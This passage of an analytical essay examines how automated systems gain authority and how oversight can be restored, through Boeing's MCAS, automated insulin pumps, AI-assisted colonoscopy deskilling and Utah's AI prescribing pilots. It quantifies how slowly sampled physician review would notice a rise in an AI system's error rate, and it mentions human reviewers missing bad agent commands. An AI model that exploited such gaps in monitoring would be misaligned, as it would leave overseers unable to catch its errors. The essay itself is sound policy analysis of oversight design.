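The larger limit also made safety depend more on the pilot's reaction time. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Based on FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved 1.08 degrees. The first version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees after 2.2 seconds, within the time allowed for the pilot to respond. The second version could move the stabiliser for a total of 9.3 seconds.

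Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA. Boeing also did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator, because it had put a false activation in a lower hazard class, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

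The FAA's rules encouraged reviewers to look at each change separately. For a new version of an existing aircraft, reviewers examine what the manufacturer has changed and what those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, so they fell outside the review, even though MCAS now depended on them. Boeing also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft without MCAS about how crews would respond to a faulty sensor.

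The FAA at one point raised the concern that the many differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might together require more pilot training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016, two months before Boeing expanded MCAS.

### Why 2.5 degrees was not the limit

The stated limit applied to one activation. As the FAA (2020) later explained, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already was. If the false reading continued, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot used the electric trim switch and released it. Suppose the pilot trims back c degrees after each full activation. After n activations, the stabiliser is out of position by

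n × (2.5 − c)

Boeing judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would trim back the full 2.5 degrees each time, returning the stabilizer to where it started. If a pilot trims back only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer is off by one degree after the first activation and by four after the fourth. Two activations with no correction add up to five degrees, twice the stated limit. When Indonesian investigators tried this in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move. Even a brief press of the trim switch reset MCAS, so it could follow a small correction with a much larger movement in the wrong direction.

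An AI agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase has the same kind of limit if nobody caps the number of purchases.

Boeing's staff came close to identifying the problem. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting his trim in low-speed flight. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. At a meeting two days later, staff agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS activated. They decided that false sensor readings required no redesign, because other systems would also react to them and the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison". The minutes recorded that all the changes were minimal and that there would be no extra flight tests.

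The crew could still move the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit if the electric trim failed or they switched it off. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that the wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and moves further out of trim, so the crew would have the most trouble turning it when they most needed it. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, so pilots who practised in it could not feel the difficulty.

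### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They warned in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that adjusts the stabiliser as the aircraft's speed changes. A Boeing employee whom the company had authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

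Boeing says in its defence that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it "new", and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a conclusion similar to the House report's about what the FAA understood. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing had scattered the details across many documents and separate groups, and it never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed expansion. In the last months before certification, the FAA also gave Boeing authority to approve safety assessments that covered MCAS.

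After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. The problem therefore lay partly in Boeing's choices about what to disclose and partly in rules that let the aircraft pass without anyone assessing MCAS as a whole.

Boeing's goal of letting pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training helps explain why the pilots' manual left out MCAS. New functions put that goal at risk. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. Boeing argued that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was a fair description of the high-speed version, but the FAA official who agreed did not know about the stronger one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could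 not determine whether the Boeing pilot did.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later said the company had wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail about its systems. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a safety assessment that relied on pilots to counter MCAS when it went wrong.

### Two crashes and a smaller MCAS

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair company had miscalibrated the angle-of-attack sensor, and the airline's mechanic did not detect the fault after fitting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of the flight. The false reading also set off several other warnings, which made the situation much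 more confusing than the simple stabiliser fault Boeing had expected pilots to recognise.

MCAS was one of several causes. The investigators' list of contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, includes poor coordination between the pilots and missing entries in the maintenance log. MCAS had activated on the aircraft's previous flight too, and a different crew had landed safely. Pilots could therefore manage the fault, but not reliably enough to be the main protection against it.

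After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews on 7 November 2018 to follow a revised emergency procedure, which again relied on the pilots. It told Boeing to address the software, but MCAS kept its full authority while Boeing worked on the changes. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a false sensor reading and four MCAS activations, killing all 157 people on board. Other countries grounded the MAX first, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

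The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty reading cannot trigger it. After activating once, it cannot activate again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value. It also stops moving the stabiliser before the pilot runs out of the elevator movement needed to control the aircraft, which limits its total effect rather than just each movement. Boeing also added monitoring between the flight control computers, so that surviving a stabiliser fault no longer depends on how fast the crew reacts.

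MCAS is a rare well-documented case of a regulator and a manufacturer cutting back a system's authority while keeping the system. The FAA said its review, including certification tests, took more than 60,000 staff hours. Much of the basic analysis would have been possible in 2016, when Boeing's engineers were already asking about single sensors and repeated activations.

The comparison with AI has limits. MCAS followed simple fixed rules, so its authority grew only when Boeing rewrote them, whereas an AI model can behave differently after an update even if its permissions stay the same. Nobody presented MCAS as temporary, so the case offers no evidence about expiry clauses. It does show how authority can grow in steps and what it can take to reverse one. The FAA had the power to ground every American MAX until Boeing changed the software, but it used that power only after the second crash.

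## Insulin pumps and colonoscopy: leaving automatic mode and losing practice

Boeing and the FAA reduced MCAS's authority only after two crashes. Users of the first automated insulin pump took back control much more readily. In two American studies, about a third stopped using its automatic mode within a year, mainly because it took too much work to use. Newer pumps take less work, and people leave them in automatic mode about 90% of the time.

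Automation that is easier to use carries a different risk, that people can lose skill at doing the task themselves. Researchers have studied this among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. If doctors get worse at the task without AI, switching it off becomes harder to justify, even if it didn't improve their results when it was introduced.

### Why the 670G left automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. An insulin pump delivers a small background dose around the clock, and the user adds a larger dose, called a bolus, at meals. Too much insulin can make a person pass out within hours, while too little over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and software adjusts the background dose every few minutes.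 The system is called hybrid because the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

The first such system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in September 2016. Its automatic setting, Auto Mode, depended on accurate sensor readings. Users had to calibrate the sensor two to four times a day, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Each calibration meant pricking a finger, testing the blood and entering the result.

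If the pump stopped getting usable data, it switched to a fixed dose called Safe Basal. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* explains that the pump left Auto Mode altogether if nobody fixed the problem within 90 minutes. Some alarms also ended Auto Mode, for example when glucose stayed high or something blocked the flow of insulin. To return to Auto Mode, the user had to fix the cause, which usually meant another finger prick and sometimes a new sensor.

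Under this step-down rule, Medtronic had decided in advance which conditions would end the pump's autonomy, and the autonomy stayed off until the user acted. The rule made sense because a pump that doses from a wrong reading can kill. But manual mode protected users less than it could have. The pump could pause insulin when glucose was low or approaching that level, but after the pump dropped out of Auto Mode, the user had to turn this feature on in a separate menu.

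### A third of users gave it up

Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed patients who started on the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018. Of the 79 who returned for follow-up, aged 9 to 61, at least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months. The share was 34% at six months and 33% at one year. Of the 26 people who had stopped by one year, 16 blamed the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

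Younger users gave up at a similar rate. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real‐world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults with an average age of about 16. On average, they spent 65.5% of the time in Auto Mode in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth. By then 28 of them (30%) had given it up, defined as using it less than 10% of the time. Most of the fall in the average probably came from these 28, because the other 64 must still have used Auto Mode roughly 70% of the time to produce an overall average of 51.2%.

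In *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation*, Messer and colleagues (2020) asked the 28 what had gone wrong. Their main complaints were difficult calibrations, the number of alarms, and the time it took to make the system work. Parents also mentioned the cost. Some of the 28 may have been rejecting the sensor more than the automation. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that 21 of them stopped wearing a glucose sensor altogether, and Auto Mode can't run without one.

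Some users were disappointed with their glucose control, but on average the group's time in the target glucose range rose from 50.7% to 56.9%, about an hour and a half more each day. The people who gave up were often those with the most to gain. Each additional percentage point of HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous few months, multiplied the odds of giving up by 2.7, yet HbA1c fell the most among users who started with high levels.

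The effort of using Auto Mode therefore limited delegation, but it gave people a reason to leave whether or not the pump was dosing them well. Tired users of the 670G moved away from automation because the interruptions came in automatic mode, whereas tired Claude Code users moved towards it because they were interrupted in manual mode.

How readily people left automatic mode depended on the user and on how much help they had. The limbic, a medical news site, describes a study of 276 American users in which people over 60 spent 85% of the time in automatic mode and kept this up for a year, while users under 26 began at 71% and declined. Among Australian children, use fell from 78% to 63% over six months, according to *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022). At a clinic in Qatar, Petrovski, Al Khalaf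 and colleagues (2020) ran a structured programme to start children on the pump. After a year, the children were in Auto Mode 85.6% of the time and none had dropped out, according to *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*.

### Newer pumps ask for less

In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) name frequent calibration requests and exits from Auto Mode as reasons people had given up Medtronic's 670G. Medtronic designed the next algorithm to exit Auto Mode less often. It also gave the algorithm more to do, letting it deliver a small correcting bolus every five minutes when glucose is high.

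In a trial with 157 people, the new system spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week. Adolescents reached 93.8%, compared with a median of 75.8% in the 670G's trial. Trial volunteers tend to be more diligent than ordinary patients, and about half of these already used a hybrid closed-loop system, but time in automatic mode was also high outside the trial. More than 100,000 users of Medtronic's newer pump, the 780G, spent 90% of the time in automatic mode, according to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports a median of 94% over a year among more than 9,000 users of Control-IQ, a competing system from Tandem.

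The Control-IQ figure is somewhat inflated because the analysis included only people who had used the system for twelve months in a row, which left out anyone who gave up early. The same filter would have raised the six-month figure for the 92 young 670G users from 51% to roughly 70%, still far below Control-IQ's 94%. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in age, but the newer systems seem to keep people in automatic mode much longer.

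Users of the 780G also leave more of their insulin delivery to the pump over time. Medtronic's *Extended use of MiniMed™ 780G system demonstrates increased trust in automation* (2025) followed 1,145 people for three years. The share of insulin that users delivered themselves fell from 52.4% to 41.5%, while the share from automatic corrections rose from 12.9% soon after people started to 17.2% by the third year. Medtronic interprets this as growing trust, but it could equally mean that people had become less careful about meals because the pump compensated.

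Some users have stopped announcing meals on some days, although the pump's label requires it. MiniMed (2026), Medtronic's diabetes business, examined data from 369,467 users of the 780G and found 54,553 (15%) with at least ten days on which they gave themselves no bolus at all. Those days could be spread over as much as five years, so many of these people may simply have forgotten now and then. The lapses seem to have cost them fairly little. On days without a bolus, users with the recommended settings spent 76.3% of the time in the target range, and the rest spent 69.3%. The usual goal is 70%. (The headline of the announcement is about the recommended settings, which fewer than a quarter of these users had.)

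Missed doses did matter in another study. Laugesen and colleagues, cited in MiniMed's announcement, found that children and adolescents on automated systems missed an average of 2.2 boluses a day, and that each additional miss reduced time in range by nearly 10%.

The 780G's scope grew in practice because it worked well enough when people didn't announce their meals, though nobody had widened its permissions to cover this. Skipping the announcements may be a reasonable choice for someone worn out by counting carbohydrates, and pump users are unusually well placed to make it, since they see their own glucose readings and bear the consequences. But the work that used to push people back to manual control has mostly gone, so if a newer system should have less autonomy, users would have to notice this from their readings. Those readings also can't show whether someone who has relied on the pump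 for years could still work out the doses without it.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Researchers have looked for that kind of loss among endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies. The endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well they search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI detection software analyses the same video and marks possible growths. The doctor still decides what to do about them, so hospitals delegate only part of the search.

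Four Polish centres introduced this software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. It was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. The comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software's introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it.

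The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell in all four centres. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, or fewer cancers, but both were rare enough that a real decline could have gone unnoticed.

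A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Age matters because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The centres were also much busier. The study included 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, with or without AI, even though the researchers excluded 100 from the second period at each centre. Hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

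Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and respond to some. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' sex and for whether patients were over or under 60. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should if anything have risen. The researchers also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to have changed over a few months for unrelated reasons. But a few months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades.

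A better explanation may be that the doctors kept the skill but searched less hard. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025). The study cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. A habit of searching less could carry over to days without AI, but it should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

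Outside experts disagreed about how much weight to give the study. Omer Ahmad of University College London said the findings "temper the current enthusiasm" for adopting AI quickly, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study offering direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

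### After Norwegian clinics removed the AI

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type, not only an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

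| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was higher afterwards than before, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors hardly changed in any phase. Three of the six found more at the end than at the start, and the other three found less.

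Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, but they tested different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if doctors search less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover after they stop using it.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. The trial included only six experienced doctors, and their true detection rate after AI could plausibly have been from about 23% to 31%, so a drop of five points would fit the data. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. And AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, detection without AI held steady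 after AI was introduced. But ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden a loss.

### A fallback that gets worse

Skill decay can produce a ratchet even when everyone evaluates the system fairly. The Polish rates illustrate this if we assume that AI caused the whole decline and that the mix of patients stayed the same.

Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients. With AI they found them in 253, so introducing it meant 31 fewer patients were diagnosed. A year later, the hospital runs a randomized trial. With AI the doctors still find adenomas in 253 patients per 1,000, but without it they now find them in only 224. The hospital keeps the AI because of this 29-patient difference. The trial is fair, but the AI has not improved since it was introduced, and the doctors' unaided rate has fallen. Anthropic's classifier likewise only had to outperform reviewers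 who had stopped reading the prompts.

A trial period without AI could also mislead the hospital. Suppose that without AI, the doctors' detection rate recovers by one percentage point a month, from 22.4% back to 28.4%. It would pass the 25.3% they achieved with AI after about three months. But a three-month trial would show an average of only 23.9%, so the hospital would probably turn the AI back on. It would take almost six months for the extra adenomas found later to make up for those missed early on. If the doctors never recovered, a trial of any length would favor turning the AI back on.

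Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a similar decline in doctors' unaided performance has already inflated the measured benefit of AI. They cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, their detection rate without it may have been lower than in ordinary practice before AI, and part of the measured benefit would reflect that decline.

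The example depends on AI doing worse than doctors did before they had it, which may not be true. In the Polish data, the difference between 28.4% before AI and 25.3% with it could be due to chance. If AI added 8.1 points to the original 28.4%, the detection rate would be 36.5%, and the hospital would be right to keep it by either comparison. Skill decay would then matter mainly when the software was unavailable, as it does for pilots when an autopilot disconnects. But studies of routine practice are less favourable than the trials. Pedersen and colleagues cite two that found no benefit among experienced doctors, and recommend giving AI mainly to trainees.

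A hospital can tell these situations apart only if it measured its doctors' detection rate before they started using AI. Doctors who train with AI from the beginning have no earlier rate, but they may not be worse off for having trained that way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who learned without it, though the comparison involved only six endoscopists.

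## AI prescribing in Utah: oversight that loosens by schedule

Utah has delegated more to medical AI than the Polish clinics did. It has authorised AI systems to issue some prescriptions themselves, at first with a physician approving each one. The state also specified in advance roughly how many cases physicians must check before the checks become lighter, so we can calculate how much those checks can reveal.

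### A rule set aside for twelve months

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside a state rule for one company's product through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The agency that regulates the field must also sign, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreements' main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

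An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions if the company asks. If nobody acts, the agreement lapses and the old rule applies again. The office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The limit on extensions matters more than the expiry date. If the office granted 90% of extension requests, a 12-month grant would last ten years on average without the limit and about 33 months with it (12 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)). But the limit applies only to the agreement. The office also recommends changes to state law, so a successful pilot could lead to permanent permission, as France's trial of emergency powers did.

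### Renewals and new prescriptions

Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, signed the first agreement on prescribing in October 2025. The state announced it in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

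The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed, describes the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system looks for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy. Otherwise a physician takes over. The nearly 200 eligible medicines range from vitamin D to apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

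Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, covers new prescriptions for acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system assesses photographs of the patient's face and their answers to a fixed set of questions, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It doesn't treat children, severe acne, or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Wrongly prescribing an acne cream will usually do less harm than wrongly renewing apixaban, even though starting a treatment sounds like a bigger step than renewing one.

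A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. The table shows the stages for all three companies. Legion's stages come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and other press reports.

| Physicians' role | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
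| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10%, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Sample, weekly |

The office's FAQ describes Nolla's stages somewhat differently. Two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

The office says pilots loosen "on evidence, not on schedule". Legion's agreement supports this, since it loosens oversight only if physicians agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no required values for them, so its only fixed threshold was the number of cases.

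### Doctronic's first months

After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first stage. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy) reported no serious safety incidents. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

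In a presentation to its medical licensing board, Utah said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system was generally overcautious. Agreement between physicians is a sensible benchmark, because two good physicians will sometimes choose differently. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the first five months of results. The state has begun an independent review.

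### What a run of correct cases can show

Suppose an AI system makes errors at a rate p, and physicians check n cases and find none. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If an AI gets all 100 cases right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than about 3%. With 500 correct cases, that limit falls to 0.6%. For Doctronic, the limit would be 1.2% if all 250 cases were correct and 0.24% if all 1,250 were.

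These limits hold only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the limits double, and the 500 cases rule out only rates above 1.2%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer than half.

The limits also apply only to the mix of cases that physicians saw. Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. If 5% of those were for blood thinners, physicians would have reviewed about 12, and even if all 12 were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate as high as 22%. The office now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. This is an improvement because correct vitamin renewals no longer help free riskier drugs from review.

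Nolla's pilot has the same problem with rare patients. To advance, a care pilot like Nolla's needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. If ten of the first 100 patients have such a condition and the system catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run.

The 95% requirement is also fairly easy to meet. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, by the company's count, clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of Nolla's recommendations before the pilot. With 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass 18% of the time. The FAQ calls for results across "hundreds of cases", and with 300 that chance falls to about 3%.

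### How slowly a sample reveals a change

Case counts show how the system performed during the review. It could perform worse after a later software update or with a different kind of patient, and by then physicians may be checking only a sample.

If reviewers check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the chance that a week's sample contains at least one error rises from about 10% to 33%. The first error after the rise would then appear in about three weeks on average. But even at the old rate, an error would appear about every ten or eleven weeks, so a single error wouldn't show that the system had become worse.

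A more reliable method is to count the errors in each 13-week quarter. The 260 cases in a quarter would contain 1.3 errors on average at the old rate and 5.2 at the new one. An alarm triggered by four or more errors would go off falsely in about 4% of quarters at the old rate, and would have a 76% chance of detecting the rise in each quarter after it. On average, the reviewers would notice the rise after 17 weeks.

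If the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, it will have made about 68 errors by then, 51 more than at the old rate. If physicians checked every prescription, they would see the same 260 cases in nine days.

Combining the two works better. Physicians could check 20 cases a week and, whenever they find an error, check all 200 the following week. Three or more errors in that full check would raise the alarm. Physicians would notice the rise after about five weeks on average instead of 17. In normal times this would take about 36 reviews a week instead of 20 and cause somewhat more false alarms.

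### What brings the checks back

The table compares the conditions for loosening oversight with those for tightening it, based on the FAQ and Doctronic's agreement.

| Change | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic skips advance approval for a group of medicines | 250 prescriptions in the group, and benchmarks met | The office |
| Nolla skips advance approval | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops | Nolla applies, and regulators decide |
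| One case goes to a physician | Complex or conflicting information, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Automatic, or whoever asks |
| All of Nolla's cases go back to a physician | Severe harm to a patient, critical system failure or data breach | Automatic once someone reports it |
| The agreement ends early | Any reason | The office or the company |
| The agreement ends on its expiry date | No extension | Automatic |

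Neither pilot moves to lighter review automatically, but a severe event triggers a return to stricter review without a meeting or vote. On paper, this makes oversight easier to tighten than to loosen.

The rule covers only severe events, though, and someone has to recognise and report them. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate on a renewed medicine may go months later to a clinic where no one has heard of Doctronic. Medtronic's first automated insulin pump could apply its step-down rule by itself because it measured the patient's glucose continuously.

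No such rule covers a gradual decline. Nolla needs 95% agreement to advance, but the FAQ gives no rate that would require it to return to an earlier stage. If agreement fell to 90% in the final stage, physicians would review the cases they disagreed with, and the office would have to decide whether to do more. Doctronic's agreement also has no rule for returning to an earlier stage. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Cancelling is a drastic response to a small drop in accuracy, so the office might delay it.

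### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that they had learned of the Doctronic pilot agreement only after it was made. They also argued that physicians use prescription renewals to reassess patients. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), defending the pilot's safeguards and the use of temporary regulatory relief to learn about the technology.

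The pilot continued, but the state tightened its terms. In addition to the new counting rule, the office removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and Nolla worked with the board before launching. Utah officials reduced the system's scope before any accident, whereas Boeing and the FAA waited for one before restricting MCAS. This was easier for Utah because physicians were still approving every prescription, so no patient or clinic had come to depend on the AI working alone.

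A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that the AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Physician review doesn't solve this if the physician sees only what the AI collected. Both could approve the same bad renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) assessed whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. It compared the AI's information with what prescribers across the country normally have when they renew a medicine. Doctronic likewise argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. This comparison is fair for a patient who would otherwise get a hurried renewal, but not for one whose doctor uses the request as a reason to check their blood pressure. Anthropic's comparison of its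 classifier with the average user had the same weakness.

In comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the office says its agreements don't affect the agency's powers. If so, the agency could stop a pilot that Utah wanted to keep.

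### Physicians' time

The best argument for moving to reviewing only a sample of prescriptions is that physicians are scarce. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that using the health workforce efficiently was one attraction of the pilot. If each review takes two minutes, checking 200 prescriptions a week takes almost seven hours, and checking 20 takes 40 minutes. The six hours saved would be enough for 24 fifteen-minute appointments. Physicians might also review each case more carefully if they had 20 to check instead of 200.

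Physicians should still spend some of the saved time reviewing randomly chosen cases. The hard cases that reach them are mostly those the AI identified as hard, but reviewing a random sample can also catch errors in cases that looked routine.

Physicians can also save this time without AI by writing longer prescriptions for stable patients, though this too means fewer occasions to reassess them. To support its case, Doctronic cites a 2024 American Medical Association article whose title says physicians can save two hours a day "with annual prescription refills".

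Spending less time on review also makes full review harder to restore. A company that checks 20 prescriptions a week needs ten times as much physician time on the day a severe event triggers the step-down rule. Unless it keeps physicians on call, patients will have to wait. A week's delay matters little for an acne cream, but a patient who runs out of apixaban could have a stroke.

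## How the cases compare, and which designs keep a grant temporary

Utah's pilots have an expiry date, a limit on extensions and a rule that can reinstate physician approval. Most of the other delegations began with none of these. The table compares the nine cases, with separate rows for the two kinds of medical automation because they turned out differently.

| Case | What the system took over | Planned end | What happened | Who could reverse it | Who bore the cost of errors | Did the human alternative still work? |
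|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approving an agent's commands | None | Became the default in six months | Users, administrators, Anthropic | Users, employers, their customers | Available, but testers caught few bad commands |
| French cameras | Choosing which footage operators check | March 2025 | Lapsed, revived, now runs to 2030 | Parliament | People filmed, operators | Yes |
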